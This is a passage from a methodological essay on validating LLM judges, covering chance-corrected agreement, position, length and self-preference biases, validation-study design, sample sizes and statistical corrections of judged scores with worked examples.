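The study by Norman and colleagues, which the first section mentioned for its repeatable but biased judges, shows how much these measures vary in practice. It covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments, which the researchers collected in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | What the labels record | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
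|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 2,391 | Human preferences between two answers | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer was chosen over a rejected one | 0.62–0.90 |

The ranking of the judges changed considerably between benchmarks, with 11 of the 21 moving by four or more places. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. According to the paper's text, Claude Opus 4.6 was too, but the paper's results table lists it fourth on RewardBench.

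Some of these changes in rank probably mean little, because neighboring judges on MT-bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The fall of Llama 3.3 70B is harder to dismiss, because its kappa on JudgeBench is 0.28, compared with 0.88 for the best judge. A judge can evidently match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at recognizing correct answers.

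### Why 85% agreement appeared beside a kappa of 0.48

The first section mentioned the gap between 85% agreement on MT-bench and a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-bench has three labels: answer A, answer B and tie. But with 85% observed agreement and chance agreement of one third, kappa is 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71, which is impossible if the three labels are equally common.

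The different definitions explain most of the gap between the 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48. The agreement figure excludes every item that the human labeled a tie. The paper doesn't mention any such exclusion for kappa, and it describes the MT-bench labels as including ties, so the two figures seem to cover different sets of items.

The original MT-bench study supports this reading. Each of the two agreement figures that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4, without and with ties, has its own kappa:

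| Agreement between GPT-4 and humans | Observed | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| With ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

A simple example also comes close to the published number. Suppose a fifth of the human labels are ties, and the judge never declares a tie but matches 85% of the other labels. Its agreement over all items is 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47.

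RewardBench, which has no ties, provides another check. Chance correction alone would put kappa about 9 points below agreement, on average over the 21 judges. The study reports a gap of about 10 points, compared with 39 on MT-bench.

A kappa near 0.5 is believable for verdicts that include ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which also counted ties as a third label on MT-bench, found kappas of 0.52 to 0.55 for its best combinations of model and prompt. Raw agreement does overstate how much better a judge does than guessing, but correcting for chance turns 85% agreement without ties into a kappa of about 0.70. Most of the further drop to 0.48 comes from including ties.

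Whether ties are counted also affects the measured agreement between two judges. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 66% of comparisons with ties included and on 82% without them. A paper should therefore state how it treats ties for every figure it reports, including ties that result from a judge changing its verdict when the answers swap places.

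### Position bias and repeatability

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers who show each pair in both orders can measure it in two ways. One measure, used in the first section, is how far one position's share of the verdicts is from 50%. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order.

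Flip rate and position bias can differ a great deal. In Norman and colleagues' data, Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped on similar shares of MT-bench pairs (18.1% and 18.9%), but their reported position bias was 2.0 and 19.2 points, respectively. Minimax was also less repeatable (0.89 against 0.99), so many of its flips were probably random, whereas Qwen's mostly favored one position. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a repeatability figure.

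Qwen's reported flip rate and position bias are not quite consistent. If every flip favored the same position, a flip rate of 18.9% would move that position's share only 9.5 points away from 50%, but the reported bias is 19.2 points. That figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares, or ties may have affected the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same problem, with a flip rate of 12.2% and a reported bias of 12.5 points. The bias may therefore be only half as large as reported. The main finding still holds, because Qwen almost always repeated its choice when the order stayed the same but changed it on nearly a fifth of pairs when the order changed.

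Flip rates also depend on the items. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Zheng and colleagues ran a deliberately hard test in which both answers in each pair came from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of these pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties removes most of the advantage a response gains from its position. Randomizing the order averages out the bias over many pairs, but individual verdicts are still affected.

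### Length bias

A judge has length bias if it prefers longer answers even when they are no better. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is some evidence against length bias but doesn't rule it out, because longer answers are sometimes better. A fair judge could therefore show a positive correlation, and a judge that undervalued thorough answers could show none.

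An experiment can separate length from quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and had GPT-4 put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. These models are old, but the method works for any judge.

Another approach is to compare the judge with people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three LLM judges and 151 people rate how 25 models answered everyday prompts. One question was whether an answer gave more information than the user had asked for. The judges' average ratings of each model on this question correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human averages. Contreras sees this as a sign of length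 bias, but most of the difference could be noise, because the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction for noise, which divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises 0.44 to about 0.79.

### Self-preference bias

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that rates its own answers highly may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) criticizes studies that only compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives others' answers, and uses independent "gold" judgments to estimate the answers' actual quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality.

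Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify another source of error. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to favor the same wrong answer when grading, whoever wrote it. This looks like self-preference but comes from a lack of knowledge. They estimate that accounting for this effect could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

Human votes can also serve as the baseline. Arena (2026), the organization behind Chatbot Arena, found that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than human voters did. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, extended the comparison from a judge's own responses to all models from its company. They had five judges choose between answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. For each judge, they calculated how much more it favored each company's models than the voters did, then subtracted the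 average for other companies from the figure for the judge's own company.

On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored its own developer's models 0.19 higher than voters did, Claude Opus 5.5 0.17 higher and Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.13 higher. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models 0.14 lower, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models. Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic's models, a bias that distorts a ranking as much as self-preference does but that a check for self-preference alone would miss. Voters are not neutral either, so these figures show where judges and voters differ but not which of them is right.

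### The five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a minimum procedure for validating a judge before use:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure repeatability over at least three runs at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness), with caching off so that the system doesn't just return a stored answer.
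4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The steps take little effort and would expose many of the problems described above. Their main weakness is that they rely on kappa, which needs a clear rule for ties and can mislead when violations are rare. For a judge used to detect rare violations, sensitivity and specificity should be the main results. The last step is also too narrow, since strong position bias matters at any level of repeatability. The protocol also has no check for self-preference. Researchers should add one whenever the judge will compare its own developer's models with others.

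### Single items and system averages

"The judge agrees with humans" can mean that its verdicts on single responses match human verdicts, or that its average scores rank whole systems in the same order as human scores do. Averages are usually easier to get right because random errors partly cancel.

Contreras reports correlations between human and judge ratings at both levels for the same 300 responses. For single responses, they ranged from 0.14 for deference (leaving decisions to the user) to 0.60 for guardedness (holding back from a request). After averaging by model, the correlations for these traits were 0.38 and 0.78. The judges could therefore give a fair idea of which models are more guarded, even though many of their ratings of single responses would differ from people's. Even the averages are weak evidence about deference, because with only 25 models a correlation of 0.38 could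 be due to chance. All these correlations may also be somewhat high, because Contreras chose the responses to cover a wide range of judge scores.

Han and Kim tested whether a ranking can be good even when agreement on single items is low. They compared nine systems, which form 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs of systems in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
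| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

A random order would match on about 18 pairs. The kappas are low partly because each comparison has only one visitor's vote. The study also excluded human ties but counted every tie from a judge as a disagreement, and these ties made up 12% to 22% of the judges' verdicts. Two judges still produced almost the same ranking as the humans. Luna did not, but it ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have worsened its results.

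Averaging more verdicts does not remove errors that consistently favor certain systems. For example, human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges both ranked it fourth. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts for each of 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. Opus failed to do so on eight pairs at any sample size, Sonnet on six and Luna on 16.

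A second judge is only a partial safeguard. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but each got only one pair wrong, and it was the same pair.

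## Designing a validation study

The figures in the previous section come from validation studies, in which people label a set of items and researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. Several design choices determine what such a figure means, and most are hard to correct after the items have been labeled.

### The claim and the acceptance threshold

A team should first write down the claim it hopes to publish, specifically enough to test. An example is "With this prompt, our judge catches at least 80% of the safety violations in our chatbot's replies", rather than "our judge is reliable". The 80% is the acceptance threshold, the lowest result at which the team will use the judge, and it should depend on how the judge will be used. In the earlier example with 1% violations, a team that needs at least half of the judge's flags to be correct should set a specificity threshold of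 about 0.991.

A team that picks the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just below them. The lower end of the confidence interval should also meet the threshold, since even a judge that gets ten out of ten verdicts right has an interval that starts at about 70%.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of choosing a grader by a rule fixed in advance. The researchers adapted part of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, to Japan. A grader decides whether a response meets each of about 13 criteria that physicians wrote for the conversation. The researchers compared nine grader configurations on 997 physician-labeled criteria, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A configuration counted as not inferior if the 95% interval for its difference from the best one stayed above −0.03. Among those,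 the rule was to choose a model that ran on the team's own machines, then the cheapest commercial one, and to exclude any grader that repeated fewer than 90% of its verdicts. The team selected Qwen3.8-27B, which had a macro-F1 of 0.851 (0.826 to 0.874).

The rule also included a reference line of 0.756, the agreement between two physicians, and all nine configurations passed it. As with the majority votes discussed earlier, this comparison favored the graders, because they were compared with labels that a review had settled, while the physicians were compared with each other. Against the settled labels, the first and second physician on each case scored 0.858 and 0.898, partly because their own verdicts had shaped those labels.

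Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, would accept their grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' values or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study, because with few labels the interval is so wide that a poor grader can pass. That weakness did not affect the result here, since the grader scored 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904. The researchers fixed their grading procedure before testing any models, but they do not say whether this included the acceptance rule.

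### Which outputs to label

The labeled items should be a random sample of the outputs the judge will grade. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, agreement between two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which of 11 models wrote the answers. A judge's accuracy may vary as much.

Neither of the two medical studies above sampled answers from all the models it scored. Hisada and colleagues ranked 18 models, including small Japanese ones, but their labels cover answers from three commercial models outside that group. Zhao and colleagues scored ten models but validated the grader on the answers of only one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and on only one of their two sets of open-ended questions. Their figure of 0.930 applies to that model's answers to those questions, and extending it to the other nine models is an assumption.

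When violations are rare, a purely random sample wastes most of the labels on harmless responses. The team can instead over-sample the responses that the judge flagged, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose a judge flagged 600 of 10,000 responses, and the team labels 200 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labeled | Violations among labeled | Estimated violations in the group |
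|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 120 | 360 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 200 | 2 | 94 |

Among the labeled items, the judge caught 120 of 122 violations, a sensitivity of 98%. But each labeled item in the passed group represents 47 responses, while each one in the flagged group represents only three. With these weights, the judge caught about 360 of 454 violations, or 79%. Weighting raises the specificity from 71% to 97%.

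The 79% sensitivity is still uncertain, because the estimate of 94 missed violations is based on two items. The 95% interval for a rate of two in 200 is about 0.3% to 3.6%, which gives 26 to 336 missed violations and a sensitivity of 93% to 52%. The team would have done better to label fewer flagged responses and more passed ones. If the judge gives a score, responses just below the cutoff can form a third group with its own weight, since they probably include many of the missed violations.

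### Blinding the raters

Raters should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own, because accepting a plausible verdict is easier than working one out. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), reviewers who looked at the automated grading found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. But when people scored answers themselves, only 40% of their scores came within ten percentage points of the automated ones. Much of this gap is ordinary disagreement between people, since two people came that close to each other only 46.7% of the time. Even so, the 96% should not be read as the grader's accuracy.

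Raters should also not know which model produced an answer, but this can be hard to hide. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work products made by people and by models. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but warn that style could reveal the source. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Asking raters afterwards to guess the source would show how well the blinding worked.

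### Separating tuning from testing

Developers usually revise a judge's prompt several times after looking at its mistakes. Each revision fits the prompt more closely to the items they looked at, so accuracy on those items overstates accuracy on new ones. They should set the test items aside before the first revision. Responses to the same question resemble one another, so they should all be in the test set or all be left out of it.

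*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of instructing a model to grade on a numerical scale. It tested them with five models on four sets of items that had expert scores. The simplest method, a single prompt with the scoring rubric, usually did best. The table shows that method's results with GPT-4.1. The error is the average distance from the expert score, adjusted for the length of each scale.

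| Set | Items | Error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (school essays) | 235 | 0.134 (0.117–0.150) |
| HarmBench (responses to harmful requests) | 596 | 0.098 (0.081–0.115) |
| BioTAQ (biology answers) | 48 | 0.120 (0.086–0.163) |
| TwistDNA (attempts to order DNA through a website's interface) | 70 | 0.038 (0.019–0.060) |

Two of the other methods needed examples for tuning, so the researchers generated synthetic ones and kept the expert-graded items for testing. One of these methods, an automatic prompt optimizer called DSPy, raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 0.098 to 0.469. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimizer overfitted to the synthetic examples. Only a test on separate, real items could reveal such overfitting. The separation was incomplete because the model that wrote the synthetic examples saw real items. This does not affect the results for the single rubric,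 which involved no tuning.

The researchers then compared GPT-4.1 with three nonexperts on the essays and three on the biology answers. They had chosen this grader for its results on the other two sets, which is a sound way to avoid picking one that did well on these tasks by chance. Its error was 3 points lower than the nonexperts' on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. These figures come from a regression with a separate term for each grader. Those terms overlap with the difference the regression is meant to estimate, because every grader is either a person or the model. Without them, the gaps are 3.7 points on essays and 5.3 on biology, both significant. In either analysis, three people per task are too few to represent nonexperts in general. The report supports trying a plain rubric before a more elaborate method, but it does not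 specify what error would be low enough for a given use.

Choosing the best of several judges is also a form of tuning. Hisada and colleagues used 997 items to choose among nine configurations, then reported the winner's score on those same items. If all nine were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 0.018 too high by chance. The real effect is probably smaller, because all nine graded the same items and so had much of their chance error in common.

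### How many items to label

For a proportion p, such as the share of verdicts that match the labels, the number of independent items needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus d is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an agreement of 0.90 within three points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 items.

| Margin | Items if agreement is 0.90 | Items if agreement is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
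| ± 5 points | 139 | 246 |
| ± 3 points | 385 | 683 |
| ± 2 points | 865 | 1,537 |
| ± 1 point | 3,458 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula becomes inaccurate for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, where the Wilson interval is better.

Sensitivity depends only on the truly positive items, so estimating it with the same precision requires 385 of them. If 5% of responses are violations, a random sample of 385 will contain about 19, and the margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 will be about 13 points. Finding 385 violations by random sampling would require labeling about 7,700 responses, which is the main reason to over-sample violations.

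Showing that a judge's agreement exceeds a threshold can take more data than estimating that agreement. Suppose a judge's true agreement is 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90. With 385 items, the lower end of the interval has only about an even chance of clearing the threshold. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 720 items.

### Many checks from few responses

These calculations assume independent items. Rubric grading breaks this assumption because each response yields many verdicts. Zhao and colleagues' 1,296 labeled verdicts came from 159 responses, about eight each. A grader that misunderstands a response may get several of its verdicts wrong.

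Survey researchers handle this with the design effect. If each response has m checks and the errors within a response have a correlation of ρ, the checks are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = number of checks / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 1,296 checks from 159 responses, it works out as follows:

| Correlation of errors within a response | Effective number of checks | Margin around 90% agreement |
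|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,296 | ± 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 756 | ± 2.1 points |
| 0.3 | 412 | ± 2.9 points |
| 1 | 159 | ± 4.7 points |

Researchers rarely know in advance how correlated the checks of the same response are, but they can account for this correlation with a cluster bootstrap. They draw responses at random with replacement, keep all the checks of each one, and recompute the agreement. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions and obtained an interval of 0.915 to 0.945.

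The cluster can also be a question or a source document. In RAND's comparison on biology answers, Dev and colleagues ran the model at its least random setting, but their regression counted three gradings of each of the 48 answers as 144 observations. That probably made the result look more precise than it was.

### Choosing items to save labels

Experts' labels can be too expensive for several hundred items. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, propose a way to choose a small subset for them to label. It relies on other language models, which can score every item cheaply:

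1. Have the judge and several other models score all the items, and compute the judge's average agreement with the other models.
2. Draw 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows.
3. Compute the same agreement within each subset, and keep the subset where it comes closest to the figure for all items.
4. Have people label that subset, and use it to estimate the judge's agreement with people.

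A subset that represents the judge's agreement with other models well may also represent its agreement with people. The researchers tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, on budgets of 5 to 50 items. On average, subsets chosen this way gave estimates 18.7% closer to the true agreement than random subsets did, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In the most favorable example, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 random ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67.

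The advantage is much less visible in a single study. When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but it won only 53.8% of individual trials, and about half of those with 50 labels. A team runs its validation study once, so it should expect Metric Match to improve its chance of a smaller error only slightly.

Metric Match improves the estimate, not the interval around it. The subset it chooses is not a simple random sample, so the usual interval formulas don't strictly apply. It therefore suits early decisions, such as whether a judge is worth developing further. In a test of a similar use, deciding whether a judge's agreement exceeds 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, Metric Match was correct in 57% of the cases where only one of the two methods was correct. A random sample with known weights is safer for a published claim with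 an interval.

### Validating the final label

Published results often combine many verdicts into one label or score, and accurate verdicts do not guarantee that the combined result is accurate. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, where reviewers accepted nearly all the grading, the final scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with human scores and were 6.4 points too high. Hisada and colleagues found that two graders with almost the same macro-F1 on single criteria, 0.851 and 0.846, lowered the average case score by 0.046 and 0.141 respectively.

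The scoring rule can also magnify the grader's errors. Zhao and colleagues give a response no points if the grader finds a single critical error in it, so a false alarm on one criterion can remove the credit for all the others. The 0.930 does not measure how often this happens.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) validated the labels used to compute its results. The paper compares SAR, a new method that makes a model describe hidden behaviors it acquired in training, with an earlier method called IA. LLM judges decided whether each description was correct, whether a wrong one named a made-up behavior, and whether a correct one was broad or narrow. To check these three decisions, the researchers sampled 173, 97 and 69 responses, respectively, over-sampling rare verdicts. The first author, three volunteers and two language models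 rated the samples using guidelines fixed beforehand, without seeing the judge's verdict or which method produced the description.

The judges agreed modestly with the majority of raters, with kappas of 0.53, 0.38 and 0.15. These kappas come from deliberately unbalanced samples, so they might differ for the full data. For the main results, the researchers weighted the raters' votes to match the full data. The table shows how often each method's descriptions named a made-up behavior.

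| Whose labels | IA | SAR | Reduction with SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 59% | 29% | 51% |
| All raters | 59% | 35% | 41% |
| Volunteers only | 51% | 40% | 22% |

SAR does better in every row, so the direction of the result is well supported. Kutsyk and Zieliński still write that SAR "roughly halves" the rate, which fits the judge's labels better than the raters'. The validation changed another result much more. In one experiment, the judge counted 420 of SAR's descriptions as correct and broad, but the estimate from the raters' labels is only about 110 to 150.

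In six of seven experiments, the correction did not change which method found the true behavior more often. In the seventh, the judge had marked 3% of SAR's descriptions and 9% of IA's as correct, and the corrected rates were 40% and 15%. This reversal is weak evidence because the judge had rejected 97% of SAR's descriptions and the raters checked only about seven of those, so each one could move the estimate by about 14 points. Confidence intervals would have shown this uncertainty, but the paper gives none for its corrected rates.

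### The grader checks for OpenAI's benchmarks

OpenAI checked the automated grader for its 2025 benchmark HealthBench by comparing GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the 29,511 physician-graded responses and got 0.707. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians' macro-F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics, and attributes the grader's modest score mainly to this disagreement. That is plausible, since graders tested by Hisada and colleagues scored about 0.67 against individual physicians on 52 HealthBench conversations and 0.851 against the team's own settled labels, though the two checks were also in different languages.

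Although the HealthBench check was large, the physicians graded responses on only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most criteria in the benchmark apply to a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied the same grader to search summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. The physician labels therefore support using the grader on the general criteria, but any claim about its accuracy on the rest is an extrapolation.

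*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. A judge marked thousands of small requirements as met or not met, and the final score was a weighted average of these marks. To validate the judge, human experts graded attempts to reproduce five papers. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the F1 on individual requirements was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and the paper calls it a "reasonable stand-in for a human judge". But with only five papers, even thousands of graded requirements provide little evidence about how the judge's accuracy varies from paper to paper. The F1 also does not measure the error in a final score, such as the best agent's score of 21.0%.

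For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader to compare two work products. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They offer it as a cheaper and faster option but still recommend human experts and do not provide automated grades for every task, which fits the evidence.

*MKA* (2026), a later benchmark of professional tasks, adapted GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail criteria. On 50 tasks, its grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time (94.7% to 97.6%), and people agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. The paper describes the grader's agreement as 96.4% of human agreement, but the grader disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times the 0.2% rate at which people disagreed with one another.

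The main validation studies in this section differ in whether they report uncertainty and whether they state what result would have been good enough:

| Study | 95% interval for the main agreement or error figure | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | Yes, from resampling cases | Yes, fixed beforehand |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, from resampling responses | Yes, but no statement of when they fixed it |
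| Dev and colleagues | Yes, from resampling items | None stated |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | No | None stated, though they fixed the rating guidelines beforehand |
| Starace and colleagues | None in the main results table | None stated |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | None in the main text | None stated |

Even Hisada and colleagues, who fixed a rule beforehand, used it mainly to choose among graders. The rule did not establish how accurate a grader has to be to rank 18 medical models, some of which differ by less than 0.01 in their final scores.

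## Correcting a judged score and giving it a confidence interval

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct the judge's scores. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a screening test's errors distort their estimate of how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

### Why the raw score is biased

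Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect, so that sensitivity describes how it handles right answers and specificity how it handles wrong ones. If a share x of the answers is right, the judge accepts a share y, given by the same formula as for flagged violations:

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The bias is the difference between the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects:

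y − x = (1 − specificity) × (1 − x) − (1 − sensitivity) × x

These two kinds of error cancel at only one value of x. For the judge from the first section's example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, that value is 75%:

| Answers that are right | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

This judge makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. Solving the first equation for x gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

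x = (y + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. If the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the estimate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.50. The formula can give impossible results, such as −8% for a raw score of 25%, because this judge should accept 30% of answers even if all of them are wrong. Lee and colleagues replace estimates below 0 with 0 and estimates above 1 with 1.

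### The interval around the corrected score

The corrected score has two sources of uncertainty. One is the test set, the n answers that only the judge has graded. The other is the validation set, which supplies the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If it contains m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

variance = (T + V) / J²

T = y(1 − y) / n

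V = (1 − x)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + x² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

T is the test-set part and V is the validation-set part. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 test answers, and the team measured a sensitivity of 0.90 on 100 right answers and a specificity of 0.70 on 100 wrong ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to T + V | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test answers | 0.000240 | 24% |
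| Specificity, from 100 wrong answers | 0.000525 | 53% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 right answers | 0.000225 | 23% |

The sum is 0.00099, and dividing it by 0.60² gives a variance of 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.052, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.10. The corrected score is therefore 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. The naive interval around the raw score, 0.57 to 0.63, is less than a third as wide and does not contain the corrected score.

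Grading more answers with the judge would hardly narrow the interval, because three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the validation set. Even unlimited test answers would only shrink it to 0.41–0.59. A validation set of 400 right and 400 wrong answers, with the same 1,000 test answers, would shrink it to 0.43–0.57.

Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each validation count, which makes the interval more accurate for small samples. In this example, their interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60, so the simple formula is good enough.

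### How well the correction works

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 validation answers. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true scores. Their 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. The naive intervals almost never contained it, except near the score where the judge's errors cancel out.

They then estimated the win rates of six older models from Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each trial, they set aside a random 10% of the comparisons as the validation set and treated the human votes as correct. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

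Wide intervals matter when the goal is to rank models. The table shows how often the estimated win rates ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | Validation share | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, so the correction mostly added noise when the validation set was small, though it helped when the set was larger. A correction can therefore make a ranking worse even if it improves every individual score on average. The raw scores did worse in the last row, probably because fewer comparisons were left for the test set.

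### How to divide the labels

A team with a fixed number of human labels can choose how many to spend on right answers and how many on wrong ones. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues derive the rule

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/y − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

The rule assigns more labels to wrong answers when the judge accepts few answers or has low specificity. The team first labels a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each type, to get rough error rates.

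Suppose only 10% of a model's answers are right, so the example judge accepts 36%. The rule divides 200 labels into 151 wrong answers and 49 right ones, which gives a margin of 12.1 points, compared with 14.4 for an equal split. A plain random sample of 200 answers would contain about 180 wrong and 20 right ones and give a smaller margin of 11.4 points. The rule does worse here because it assumes a nearly perfect judge. It also doesn't account for the work of finding right answers, since a team would have to label about 490 random answers to find 49. The rule is more useful when a team already knows which answers are right, for example because it wrote them.

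### When human labels alone are more precise

A team with 200 human-labeled answers could also ignore the judge and report the share that the humans labeled right. If those answers are a random sample of the model's answers and half are right, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or 6.9 points. The Rogan-Gladen interval in the worked example had a wider margin of 10.3 points, although it used 1,000 judged answers in addition to the 200 human labels.

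Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the test set is unlimited, the correction can give the more precise result only if both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.90, it is more precise if the true score is between about 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so easier comparisons can make the correction worthwhile even with a weaker judge.

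### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labeled answers are a random sample of those being evaluated, the labels also provide a direct estimate of the score, which the formula doesn't use.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes better use of such a sample. It takes the judge's average score on the test set and subtracts the judge's average error on the validation set:

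estimate = judge's average on the test set − average of (judge's score − human score) on the validation set

Suppose the 200 validation answers are a random sample, and people accept 100 of them while the judge accepts 120. The judge's scores are 10 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%. The method requires no assumption about how the judge works, and it also applies to numerical scores.

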